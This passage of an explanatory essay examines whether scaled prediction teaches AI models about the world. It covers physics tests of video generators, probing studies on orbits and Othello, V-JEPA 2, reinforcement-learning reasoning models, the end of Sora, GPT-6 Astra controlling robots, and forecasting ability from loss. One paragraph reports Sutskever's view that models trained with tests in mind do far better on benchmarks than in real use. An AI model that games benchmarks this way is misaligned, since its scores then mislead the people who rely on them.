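In the maze task, a red circle has to slide along the path to a green one without crossing a wall. The 78% figure counts a maze as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the model could have reached that figure while succeeding on as few as 14% of single attempts, so it may not solve mazes reliably. Results also depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. In the symmetry task, the best and worst prompts differed by 40 percentage points on recognizable shapes and by 64 on random patterns.

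Wiedemer and colleagues reasonably conclude that a low score shows only the minimum a model can do, because a better prompt might reveal more. Sora 2's improvement on the verified physics test supports this. It is harder to know which part of the system solved a task, because Google's interface passes each prompt through a language model that rewrites it. The team says this language model probably solved the Sudoku puzzles. They found that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably solve the mazes or the symmetry task from the picture alone, which is good evidence that the video model solved them itself.

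Solving mazes is a more flexible ability than copying the nearest training clip, and the results of Kang and colleagues gave no reason to expect it. But tasks involving mazes, patterns and outlines don't test mechanics. The Veo 3 researchers left systematic measurement of physics to existing benchmarks, so their own evidence on physics consists of a dozen videos per task, and they took a single success as a sign of ability. Veo 3 also outlined objects better against a green background than a white one (0.74 against 0.66), which fits the idea of matching by appearance. The researchers suspect this is because green screens are so common in video.

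Veo 3 does much better than Veo 2, and the team takes this as a sign that the remaining failures will not last. They tested both models through Google's public interface and compared only their output, so the results can't show how much of the improvement came from scale.

### Orbits without gravity

All these tests judge a model by the videos it generates. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know what a model has learned when it predicts correctly, and they used planetary orbits as their test because the history is well known. Kepler described the orbits as ellipses and could predict them accurately. Newton later explained them with a law of force that also covers situations Kepler's ellipses do not.

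The team simulated 10 million sequences of planets moving around suns, about 20 billion tokens, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. Its predictions for new solar systems were nearly perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 (R² is the share of the variation that a model accounts for, so 1 is perfect). They then retrained it to give the force on each planet, which Newton's law makes a simple function of the state:

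F = G × m₁m₂ ÷ r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The predicted forces were poor. The researchers used a program that searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, and it found a different law in each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force depended on cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)) and not on distance at all. When the researchers gave a comparison model the true state directly, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time.

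They found something similar in Othello, a board game in which different sequences of moves can lead to the same position. They scored each network on two measures:

respecting states = probability of the same answer, given the same state

distinguishing states = 1 − probability of the same answer, given different states

A transformer trained to predict moves scored 0.70 on the first measure and 0.62 on the second. An untrained one scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict the game had made the network worse at telling boards apart. This is probably because many different boards allow the same next moves, so a network can predict legal moves without distinguishing those boards. When the team retrained networks to reconstruct the board, the reconstructions often had some pieces wrong but still allowed the right set of legal moves.

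This directly challenges the compression argument. In the long run, the best compression of planetary data should include the law that generated them, but the network predicted the data almost perfectly without it.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) replied in *From Kepler to Newton* that the tokens were partly to blame. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so the network began with no information about which bins were neighbours. After training, its internal map of positions was still rough, with an R² of 0.86, and a network can't compute a force that depends on distance if it can't measure distance well. Liu and colleagues used plain coordinates instead. They also added noise to the past positions during training so that the network learned to recover from its own small errors.

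The network still did not fully encode the force while it could draw on the last 100 positions. It encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). When the researchers limited it to the last two positions, the result was reversed, and the R² for force rose to 0.999. For short time steps Δt, Newton's laws give

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + Δt² × force ÷ mass

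so two positions and the force are all that a prediction needs. A network with a long history can fit a curve to it and continue the curve.

The study shows that an ordinary transformer can learn something like Newton's law, which the earlier results had put in doubt. But the network that learned ellipses also predicted long stretches of orbit more accurately, because a long history averages out noise. Someone choosing between the two networks by prediction error would therefore have picked the one that learned ellipses. Liu and colleagues conclude that good prediction is "necessary but not sufficient" for a world model. Their own test is also limited, because they showed that a linear probe can read the force from inside the network, but not that the network uses this knowledge on a new task, which was the question Vafa and colleagues had asked.

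### Predicting without pixels

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who worked at Meta for many years, has a different complaint about video generators, which is that they are trained to predict every pixel. He agrees that machines should learn about the world largely from video. *A Survey* (2025), a review of robot learning, summarises his view that people build their internal models of the world through vision. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), which LeCun co-wrote, uses the example of a field to illustrate the problem with predicting pixels. The path of an object moving through the field is predictable, but the exact position of each blade of grass is not, and a model that generates pixels has to predict both.

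Their alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder turns video into a grid of vectors, and the model predicts the vectors of missing patches instead of their pixels. Training reduces

|P(E(x)) − E′(y)|

where x is a video with patches removed, y is the whole video, E is the encoder, P is the predictor and E′ is a slowly updated copy of the encoder. The bars stand for the total difference between the two sets of numbers, counted only over the missing patches. The obvious danger is that the encoder might give the same output for every video, which would make prediction perfect and useless. To prevent this, the training procedure never adjusts E′ to reduce the error, and only lets it follow E gradually.

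The team trained V-JEPA 2, whose encoder has up to a billion parameters, on more than a million hours of internet video. A classifier on top of it recognised 77.3% of actions in Something-Something v2, a test that depends on motion more than appearance. Average accuracy on six tests rose by 4 points to 88.2% when the team increased the number of videos from 2 million to 22 million, enlarged the model, trained it for longer and used higher-resolution clips.

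V-JEPA 2-AC combines the frozen V-JEPA 2 encoder with a new 300-million-parameter predictor, trained on 62 hours of video of a robot arm and data on the arm's movements. It predicts the next frame's vectors for a given movement of the arm. To carry out a task, the system is given a photograph of the goal. It uses the model to predict the results of many possible sequences of movements, picks the sequence whose result is closest to the photograph, makes the first movement, and plans again from the new camera image.

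The researchers ran the model on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. In three reaching tests, it brought the gripper to within 4 centimetres of its target. It also picked up objects and put them down elsewhere, but the researchers did part of the planning for this by supplying two intermediate photographs, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination.

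Truly random detail is less of a problem for generative models than LeCun's example of the grass suggests. A model only has to give a sensible range of possibilities for where each blade is, and once it does, the remaining loss is irreducible. His objection is stronger for detail that is predictable but unimportant, such as the typical texture of grass, which does use up capacity. Defenders of generative models reply that large ones learn to set such detail aside. Image GPT's best features for recognizing objects were in its middle layers, away from the final prediction of pixels, and Sora's compression network discards much fine detail before the transformer receives it. Motamed and colleagues add that language models learned grammar just by predicting text.

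But Image GPT also needed far more computing than a contrastive model of similar quality, so LeCun's objection is stronger as a point about computing requirements than as a claim that generative models can't learn physics. JEPA's corresponding weakness is that its planner can't use anything its encoder leaves out, and Assran and colleagues acknowledge that V-JEPA 2-AC depends on what the encoder captures. V-JEPA 2 still does sequence prediction in the wide sense, since it learns by predicting withheld parts of a sequence, and V-JEPA 2-AC predicts one frame after another. But V-JEPA 2 doesn't model the probability of the data, so it lacks the link between loss and compression on which Sutskever's argument rests.

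### Watching and acting

Most of these models learned only by watching, and Motamed and colleagues set out the case that this can't be enough. A child who pushes a cup off a table finds out what the push caused, while a model that watches cups fall has to separate causes from coincidences without intervening. They also give the opposing argument that a better grasp of physics should improve prediction, so more training may still produce it. *World Models* (2026), a survey from June, regards the question as open. It also says that current generators capture regularities, such as things usually falling downward, but do not enforce physical laws as hard constraints. That is true, but even a network that had learned the laws very well would lack hard constraints, because nothing in its design would prevent errors.

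V-JEPA 2-AC is the most useful evidence on this point. After training on a million hours of video and 62 hours of robot movements, it could do simple planning in unfamiliar rooms. A model may therefore need only a little robot data if it has trained on a lot of video, although reaching for a target is an easy test of that.

Google's Genie models offer another form of interaction. The first, from 2024, learned from video game footage without any record of which buttons the players had pressed. As Kang and colleagues describe it, the model inferred the actions from the video, and a user can then steer the scene it generates. Nvidia's Cosmos models are meant for robots and vehicles. Assran and colleagues adapted a version trained on 20 million hours of video to compare it with V-JEPA 2-AC, and believed theirs was the first reported attempt to control a robot with Cosmos. Both models did well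 at reaching, and the differences were clearer when the arm had to handle objects. Cosmos 3 followed in 2026, and its 16-billion-parameter Nano version came fourth of six on the verified physics test.

The newer benchmarks mostly test other abilities. *WorldModelBench* (2025) gives a generated video one point for each of five physical rules it obeys. Objects must not move without a force, change shape for no reason, pass through each other or float, and liquids must flow naturally. This catches obvious errors, but a video of a ball falling at half the right speed could still score all five points. *Can World Simulators Reason?* (2025) tests visual reasoning rather than physics.

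Other tests are for models that answer questions about video. Meta FAIR's *Leaderboard* covers three of these tests and includes human scores. In one, the videos come in pairs that are almost identical but have opposite answers, so a model can't succeed by recognizing the type of scene. *QuantiPhy* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested such models on more than 3,300 cases, each combining a video with text and requiring a numerical answer. The answers often sounded plausible but were numerically wrong, and the models relied more on remembered facts than on what the video showed.

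Physics-IQ has one correct future for each starting frame, so it can't test whether a model like Genie or Cosmos predicts the effects of different actions. Such a test would need footage of the same scene after several different actions. Using a model to plan a robot arm's movements tests this indirectly, because one that gets the effect of a movement wrong will send the arm to the wrong place.

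## Is scaled prediction still what drives progress at OpenAI?

Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI the day after GPT-4o came out. They had led its superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. Leike wrote that safety had taken second place to "shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. Sutskever made no such complaint. Neither of them said that scaling had stopped working, and Sutskever expressed public doubts about it only later. Their resignations are therefore some evidence about OpenAI's priorities but very little about whether scaled prediction still drove its progress.

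### One internet

In December 2024, at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, Sutskever looked back on a paper he had written ten years earlier with Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. They had trained a network to translate English into French by predicting the French sentence word by word, and concluded that a large enough network with enough data was bound to succeed. He now said that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end". Computing power keeps growing, he said, but there is only one internet, and he compared its text to a fossil fuel.

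Under the Chinchilla scaling law, a fixed supply of data limits how much a larger model can lower the loss, because increasing model size shrinks only the term for model size. With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted and a dataset of 15 trillion tokens, going from 100 billion to a trillion parameters lowers the loss by 0.04 nats per token, while the data term stays at 0.084. These models are far larger than those used for the fit, so the figures are only an illustration. Images and video offer more data, but the mixture experiments showed that they do not reliably improve a model's predictions of text.

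In his November 2025 interview with Patel, Sutskever called the years from 2012 to 2020 an age of research and those from 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He said the field was now returning to research, but with much bigger computers. He thought companies had liked scaling because it was a low-risk way to spend money, and he doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models can do.

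His main reason was that models did much better on tests than in use. He described a model that introduced a second bug when asked to fix the first, then brought back the first when asked to fix the second. He suspected that companies designed their reinforcement learning tasks with the tests in mind. He compared the resulting models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins contests, but has less aptitude for other work than a student who practises for 100.

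Sutskever now runs Safe Superintelligence, a company with much less computing power than OpenAI, so he benefits if ideas matter more than scale. Progress also continued after the interview. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and had helped to solve long-standing open problems. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that existing methods were nearly exhausted. They are compatible with his narrower claim that more pretraining alone would not be enough, because OpenAI had by then been scaling up something other than pretraining for two years.

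### Learning from results

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first of its models to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. It had learned to do this by reinforcement learning. OpenAI has not published its exact algorithm, but a common version gives the model a problem x, collects several attempts y, and changes the parameters θ by an amount proportional to

(R − b) × ∇ ln p(y | x; θ)

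Here R is the attempt's reward, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and b is the average reward over all attempts at that problem. The last factor is the direction of change that makes the attempt more probable. If one of 16 attempts succeeds, its weight is 15/16 and every other attempt's weight is −1/16, so the model becomes more likely to reason as it did in the successful attempt.

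If all 16 attempts fail, each gets a weight of zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method therefore needs a strong predictor to start from. When a model succeeds on 5% of attempts, 16 attempts include at least one success 56% of the time. A network with random parameters and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would write a particular ten-token answer about once in 10⁴⁷ tries. A pass or fail also provides at most one bit of feedback, even if the attempt ran to thousands of tokens, while in pretraining every token comes with its own right answer.

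In its R1 paper of January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that reinforcement learning alone raised its 671-billion-parameter model from 15.6% to 71.0% on AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. Similar training took a 32-billion-parameter model only to 47.0%. When the smaller model instead learned to imitate solutions written by the larger one, it reached 72.6%, so it was large enough to carry out good reasoning but much less able to discover it through reinforcement learning.

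It is less clear how much reinforcement learning adds to what a model could already do. Yue, Chen and colleagues at Tsinghua University found in 2025 that reasoning models beat their starting models when each had one try per problem, but that the starting models solved at least as many problems when each had hundreds of tries. This suggests that the training mostly makes a model reliable at things it could already do occasionally. NVIDIA researchers replied in *ProRL*, also from 2025, that longer training on more varied tasks produced solutions their starting model never found in any number of tries. Both studies used much smaller models than OpenAI's.

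On programming problems from the site Codeforces, GPT-4o ranked in the 11th percentile of human competitors and o1 in the 89th. OpenAI also published charts in which o1's accuracy on the AIME mathematics exam rose steadily with the logarithm of the computing used, both for reinforcement learning and for thinking about each problem. The charts gave no figures for the amount of computing. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, it said that it had increased both kinds of computing by another factor of ten and still saw clear gains.

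OpenAI extended the method to images with o3. Earlier models took in a picture once and reasoned about it in words, whereas o3 can crop, enlarge or rotate the picture partway through its reasoning and examine the result, for example to read a small sign in the background. OpenAI reported that o3 scored 95.7% on V*, a test of finding small details in large photographs. Ordinary image-editing tools made the new pictures, so the model did not have to predict any pixels.

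### How much of the gain comes from prediction?

OpenAI's release of GPT-4.5 in February 2025 allowed a nearly direct comparison between scaling pretraining and training models to reason. GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's largest model at the time, and it improved on GPT-4o mainly through more pretraining. It did not reason at length before answering. The table compares OpenAI's published scores for GPT-4.5 and o3-mini, a small and much cheaper reasoning model.

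| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15.0% |

Scaling up prediction improved every score, and it clearly helped factual knowledge more than training a model to reason did. But in mathematics and software, a small model trained to reason did far better than GPT-4.5, the largest model without such training. GPT-4.5 was also expensive to run, and OpenAI withdrew it from its API in July 2025.

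OpenAI has published nothing as clear for its 2026 models. It credits GPT-6 Astra to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", without saying how much each contributed. Dividing the credit exactly may not even make sense. If better pretraining raises a model's success rate on a hard problem from one in a million to one in 20, reinforcement learning can then produce most of the visible improvement, but it would have achieved nothing without the better pretraining. We can say only that OpenAI still invests in pretraining and that pretraining alone no longer explains its results.

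### The end of Sora

OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it would close Sora. The app shut on 26 April and the developer interface in September. According to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*, Sora used a lot of computing power when every leading AI company was short of it, and OpenAI wanted to focus on fewer products. The app had reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT, but by January its downloads had fallen 45%. Disney had agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and license more than 200 characters for AI video. That deal ended too, before any money was paid.

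In March, OpenAI still expected video prediction to be useful, even though it had dropped the Sora product. A spokesperson told Axios that the Sora researchers would continue to work on "world simulation" to advance robotics.

In October, OpenAI was in talks with a start-up that would adapt Sora into a professional tool for filmmakers and give OpenAI a stake in return, according to 智东西's *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. The start-up's founders are Bill Peebles, the former head of Sora, the Hollywood executive Jeffrey Katzenberg, and Sujay Jaswa, a former finance chief of Dropbox. The two sides had not settled whether the start-up would get the model's weights, the trained parameters that AI companies usually guard closely. An earlier article, The Information's *Jeffrey Katzenberg Teams Up with Former OpenAI Sora Head*, reported that the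 founders also planned to train their own video models.

OpenAI closed Sora because it was expensive and the company thought it could earn more by using the same computers for language models. That was a commercial judgment about one product, and Google and xAI carried on with video generation, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora*. The closure is therefore weak evidence about whether predicting video is a good way to learn about the world.

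### Robots without Sora

OpenAI's decision in November to dissolve its separate robotics team is more relevant to that question. The researchers moved into its main research group, and the hardware and applied teams moved into its product organization. According to Shao (2026), in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*, the company said its researchers had assumed at the start of the year that the best route to robotics was to build on models such as Sora, which must have some implicit representation of how the physical world works. They had since found that they could apply general models, including GPT-6 Astra, directly to robots.

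OpenAI says it has not given up on robots, and it plans to show its own humanoid in 2027. Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Shao he took the move to mean that OpenAI regards robotics as "no longer a special problem".

Language models have helped run robots for years. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, traces the idea to SayCan, a Google system from 2022 in which a language model broke a job such as cleaning up a spill into steps and other software moved the robot. In 2023 Google further trained a vision-language model on 130,000 robot demonstrations so that it could also predict movement, as a sequence of numbers giving the gripper's position and rotation. This model, RT-2, was the first vision-language-action model, or VLA.

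Astra writes such numbers without that extra training. The week after its release, an OpenAI employee connected it to a cheap robot arm and had it paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture. By the fifth attempt, the result was good. Researchers then tested Astra in many laboratories. At NVIDIA, for example, Yang, Khetan and Zhang studied it as a "native robot policy" in *Astranomy*. A robot's policy chooses its next action from sensor data. *Pretraining Knows What, Simulation Teaches How* (2026) cites *Astranomy* among the early work on the subject.

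### RoboLab and RoboDojo

NVIDIA also runs RoboLab, a simulated test that Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026) introduced in April to compare general-purpose policies. Its 120 tasks, each with a written instruction, include selecting the right object, stacking things and turning them over. Some depend on recognizing colours and sizes, some on relations such as "left of", and some on working out a procedure. A standard entry tries each task ten times, for 1,200 trials in total.

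*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) gives Astra's success rate on these tasks with a standard budget and with ten times that budget. The other rows come from NVIDIA's leaderboard.

| Policy | Type | Parameters | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMP1 | Language-model agent | Not given | 86.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, ten times the budget | Language-model agent | Not disclosed | 69.2% |
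| GPT-6 Astra, standard budget | Language-model agent | Not disclosed | 57.1% |
| BiMind v0.5 | VLA | 8 billion | 49.2% |
| Praxis-1 | World action model | 27.3 billion | 46.2% |
| Cosmos3-Nano-Policy | World action model | 16 billion | 36.8% |
| π0.5 | VLA | 3.3 billion | 28.0% |
| DreamZero | World action model | 14 billion | 25.7% |

Astra doubled the score of π0.5, a well-known specialised model from the company Physical Intelligence. Those scores are averages, but a second simulated test, *RoboDojo*, breaks performance down by skill. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) reports that Astra ranked first on it, ahead of 40 specialised policies, succeeding in 22.5% of trials. On tasks that require memory, Astra succeeded 38.7% of the time, against 12.1% for a specialised model called Hy-Embodied-0.5. Hy-Embodied-0.5 did better on precise manipulation, by 8.0% to 4.0%, and on long tasks, by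 14.9% to 8.3%.

In the same test, GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, succeeded in 0.9% of trials. The ability to control robots therefore seems to have appeared rather suddenly, as part of a general improvement in the model. Williams connects this ability with Astra's better spatial reasoning, which OpenAI had demonstrated by having the model build 3D models of a house and a car's transmission.

This ability is not unique to OpenAI's models. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), language models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model practised a task five times and kept only the notes and code it had written. It was then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. GPT-6.2 Astra, the November update, scored 71.0 out of 100, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored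 57.5.

GPT-6.2 Astra was perfect at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting a part onto a moving cart. Every model could walk the robot to its goal. But across 90 attempts by all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine. The successes mostly involve rigid objects and a clear plan, which suggests that much of the success comes from reasoning.

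### Delay and simulation

Astra takes an average of 18.56 seconds to make each decision, according to *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026), an article from the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网). RT-2's largest version, which was already too slow for many jobs, produced one to three commands per second. In one trial, Astra took four hours and $55 of computing to put a pen in a pen holder. The article mentions a BMW production line that allows 37 seconds to load a part, which is slightly too short for Astra to make two decisions at its average speed.

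In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), the robotics company Galbot reports that direct control used 1.132 billion tokens over 50 RoboDojo trials, or about 23 million per trial. Engineers can probably reduce this token use a good deal. *JustRUA* (2026) cites later work in which Astra agents used 65% fewer tokens and had a 14% higher success rate. But even a faster model would have to react to a slipping cup within a fraction of a second, and long reasoning is poorly suited to that.

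Another objection is that most of these results come from simulators, which simplify the physics and let researchers pause the simulation while the model computes. NVIDIA partly answers this by reporting that RoboLab ranks policies in much the same order as RoboArena, which uses real robots. This supports using RoboLab to compare policies, but their success rates in simulation may still be far from their real ones.

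The best evidence comes from tests on real robots. XDOF, a robotics infrastructure company, has two-armed robots attempt 16 tasks 30 times each, and people check the recordings for failed grasps and collisions. According to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), Astra succeeded in 19.6% of trials in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in 41.2% two months later. The newer model tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts. So the ability extends beyond simulators and is improving quickly. Two months is short for a new pretraining run of this size, so later stages of training probably account for much of the improvement, although OpenAI has not said so.

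### A defeat for video prediction, or a win for one general model?

OpenAI's change of plan could mean that predicting video turned out to be the wrong way to learn how the world works. The company had both kinds of model, favoured Sora for robots, and then switched to Astra. The physics tests make this explanation plausible, because the video models produced convincing pictures with unreliable mechanics. But OpenAI has not published a test of a robot policy built on Sora, so outsiders can't tell whether that approach failed or was never finished. Money also played a part in the decision. Shao reports an operating loss of $10.9 billion in a single quarter and pressure on the company to cut anything not central to its business.

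NVIDIA, by contrast, is building on video prediction. Its world action models start from a network that predicts video and learn to generate robot movements along with it. NVIDIA's *Beyond VLAs* argues that the networks behind vision-language-action models (VLAs) learned to describe the world, not to predict how it changes after the robot acts. The RoboLab scores do not settle this dispute. The best VLA scores slightly higher than the best world action model, and both groups include much weaker models. The scores do show that networks trained on video can compete with other specialised models at sizes small enough to run near the robot. The evidence therefore does not establish that OpenAI's decision was a defeat for video prediction.

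There is better evidence that one general model can win, if "general" means able to do many tasks. Astra, which OpenAI sells for writing, programming and office work, beat many policies designed for robots, and 虎嗅网 says it had no special training for robotics. It did this without taking in or producing sound and without generating images or video, so its success does not support using one network for every modality. The result also does not show that video is useless as training data, because OpenAI's public summary of Astra's training data includes video.

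Even that result depends on other software. In NVIDIA's ASPIRE system, a model writes a control program, studies its failures and saves what works. Astra used ASPIRE to solve 99% of the 80 tasks in LIBERO-Pro, a simulated test, according to 量子位's *英伟达开源机器人Harness！接入GPT-6 Astra一夜刷爆所有基准* (2026). These programs call separate tools to recognize objects, choose grasps and plan paths around obstacles.

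Some of the most practical results combine a general model with a specialist. 虎嗅网 reports that having Astra only review the movements a VLA proposed raised the success rate in one set of trials from 5.83% to 25.83% without retraining. Galbot's combination of Astra and π0.5 succeeded on 48% of selected RoboDojo tasks and used just over half as many tokens as direct control. Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, gave Williams another reason to expect this arrangement to last. Astra is far too large to run on a robot, so the robot would need its own small model for when its internet connection fails.

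## What can falling prediction error tell us about future capabilities?

Scaling laws let engineers estimate a model's loss before they train it. Forecasters have argued since 2020 about how well that loss predicts what the model will be able to do.

### The last bits

Much of that argument goes back to *The Scaling Hypothesis*, which Gwern Branwen wrote in response to GPT-3. The essay describes the stages a model goes through as it learns to predict English one character at a time, and gives a rough loss for each.

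| What the model has learned | Loss (bits per character) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 |
| How common each letter is | about 5 |
| Which words exist | 3–4 |
| Which words tend to occur together | under 3 |
| How to write sentences that begin to make sense | about 2 |
| How to sound human for a few sentences | 1–2 |
| Everything a human reader uses | about 0.7 |

Branwen sums up the lower rows as "the last bits are deepest". Once a model has learned spelling and common phrases, it can lower its loss further only by learning harder things, each of which helps very little. Always choosing correctly between "he" and "she" reduces the loss by less than 0.02 bits per character compared with guessing. Remembering whether a person in the story is alive or dead reduces it by less than 0.0001 bits per character. So to predict every text as well as a person could, a model would need to reason about as well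 as a person.

Branwen had not found this convincing before GPT-3. Models might have needed more text than exists to learn reasoning from prediction, or they might have kept absorbing facts without ever learning to reason. He also knew of nobody who could say which abilities a given fall in loss would bring.

He wrote that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73, but the first figure is in bits and the second in nats. In nats, the loss fell by a quarter, from 2.30 to 1.73, and the two measurements used different collections of text. GPT-3's new abilities therefore came with a smaller improvement in prediction than the essay suggests, which fits the slogan well but makes forecasting harder.

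The human benchmark is also less useful than it looked. At about four characters per token, GPT-3's 1.73 nats per token is roughly 0.6 bits per character, already below the human figure. In 2022 Shlegeris and colleagues at Redwood Research had people and models predict the same text, and people did worse than even a small version of GPT-3, though nobody thought that model understood as much as a person. The essay sets a stricter condition, that the model match people on every text, which an average loss can't show.

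*Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Branwen's follow-up of 2022, made more specific predictions, and he later added notes on some of them.

| Prediction in 2022 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Diffusion models would soon master video | OpenAI previewed Sora 21 months later |
| A successor to Gato, DeepMind's model for games, robots and text, might handle robotics, code, chat and images | Google dropped this line of research after ChatGPT; Branwen's note calls the outcome unknown |
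| The largest vision models would resist images altered to fool them | Unproven in 2025 |
| Automated theorem proving might advance suddenly | It did |
| Large companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give people direct access to their models | Wrong, and in Branwen's view his most important error |

These are good predictions for their time, especially the one about video. But Branwen reached them by watching which methods improved with more computing power, and none depends on a particular value of the loss.

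### Turning loss into a cost

In 2023 Barnett and Besiroglu tried to forecast future capabilities from the loss. *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* (Liu, 2024) explains their method, the "Direct Approach", in which a model counts as human-level at a task when a judge can't tell its writing from a person's.

Imagine an ideal judge who knows exactly how probable each token is in human writing and in the model's. When the judge reads something by a person, the evidence for a human author grows on average by the reducible loss at every token. To reach odds of T to 1, the judge needs about

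n = ln T ÷ reducible loss per token

tokens. With a reducible loss of 0.1 nats, odds of 10 to 1 take only 23 tokens. For the judge to need a whole scientific paper of 10,000 tokens, the reducible loss would have to be 0.00023 nats. Under the Chinchilla law, reducible loss falls roughly as C^−0.15, so this would take about 10¹⁷ times more computing. Real readers are much weaker judges, which makes the task easier, but Liu still put the cost of a model that writes human-like science papers at about 200 years of the world's GDP.

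OpenAI's models have since produced important results in mathematics with far less compute. A proof can be correct even if it is obviously machine-written, and reinforcement learning rewards correctness directly. The Direct Approach gives a level of loss that would be enough for human-level writing, but models can do useful work at a much higher loss.

### From loss to a skill

The scaling laws provide only a fitted curve that predicts loss from the amount of computing. Forecasting a particular skill also requires a second fitted curve that predicts the test score from that loss.

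In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) drew attention to how steeply task scores can rise as models grow. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. GPT-3 models, for example, scored near zero on short arithmetic problems until they reached 13 billion parameters, when their scores rose sharply.

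Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that sudden jumps in test performance often come from how the test is scored. If a model gets each token right with probability p and a test gives credit only for a perfect answer of ten tokens, its score is about p¹⁰, so a steady rise in p can look like a sudden jump in the score.

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of a perfect ten-token answer |
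|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Steady improvement can look like a sudden, or "emergent", ability when a test gives credit only for fully correct answers. GPT-3's progress in arithmetic looked smooth once nearly correct answers received partial credit. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the supposed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring methods.

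This explains many of the jumps, but they still matter, because someone who needs a correct sum gets no benefit from one that is nearly correct. The same multiplication may explain Astra's sudden progress on the RoboDojo tests, since a robot has to get several steps right in a row. Partial credit does not remove every jump, however. Du and colleagues (2024) found tasks on which models scored no better than chance, even with smooth scoring, until their pretraining loss fell below about 2.2.

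The best predictions of test scores now use both curves explicitly. For Llama 3, its 2024 language model, Meta first predicted ℓ, the model's loss on the correct answers to a set of school science questions. It then converted ℓ into accuracy with an S-shaped curve of the form

accuracy = floor + (ceiling − floor) ÷ (1 + exp[k(ℓ − ℓ₀)])

where the floor is the score from guessing and k and ℓ₀ are fitted constants. Meta extended its compute trend from small models to one that used nearly 4,000 times as much computing, and only slightly underestimated its score. In the same year Bhagia and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI predicted the accuracy of two larger models on four multiple-choice tests to within 2 percentage points, using small models that took about 1% of the computing.

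Those researchers chose tests that suited the method. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined published results for many tests and found that scores followed a predictable trend in only 39% of cases. Forecasters also cannot fit the S-shaped curve for a skill on which every existing model scores zero, and those are the skills they most want to know about.

Even for a skill that models already have, a lower loss does not always mean more correct answers. Suppose one model answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly and always gives its choice a probability of 0.8. Its average loss is 0.50 nats. A second model answers 85% correctly but always gives its choice a probability of 0.99. Its average loss is higher, at 0.70 nats, because whenever it is wrong it has given the correct answer a probability of only 0.01. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) works out when such reversals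 occur. It also proves that if a transformer of a certain type predicts at least one sequence accurately and confidently, it must make an error on some other sequence where its perplexity is very low. Perplexity is based on an average over tokens, so one wrong digit in a thousand tokens of working barely changes it.

### How much data is left?

Loss will keep falling with more computing only if there is also more data to train on. After OpenAI previewed Sora in 2024, people on AI forums argued that video mattered because it could supply that data. They expected training runs of 10²⁸ to 10³⁰ operations to become feasible, and thought there was barely enough text for them. They saw Sora as a sign that networks could learn from watching the world instead, and perhaps later act in it.

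The arithmetic supports them for text. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token, and the Chinchilla results favour about 20 tokens per parameter, so a run with C operations needs roughly √(20C ÷ 6) tokens.

| Training run (operations) | Tokens needed |
|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 18 trillion |
| 10²⁸ | 180 trillion |
| 10³⁰ | 1,800 trillion |

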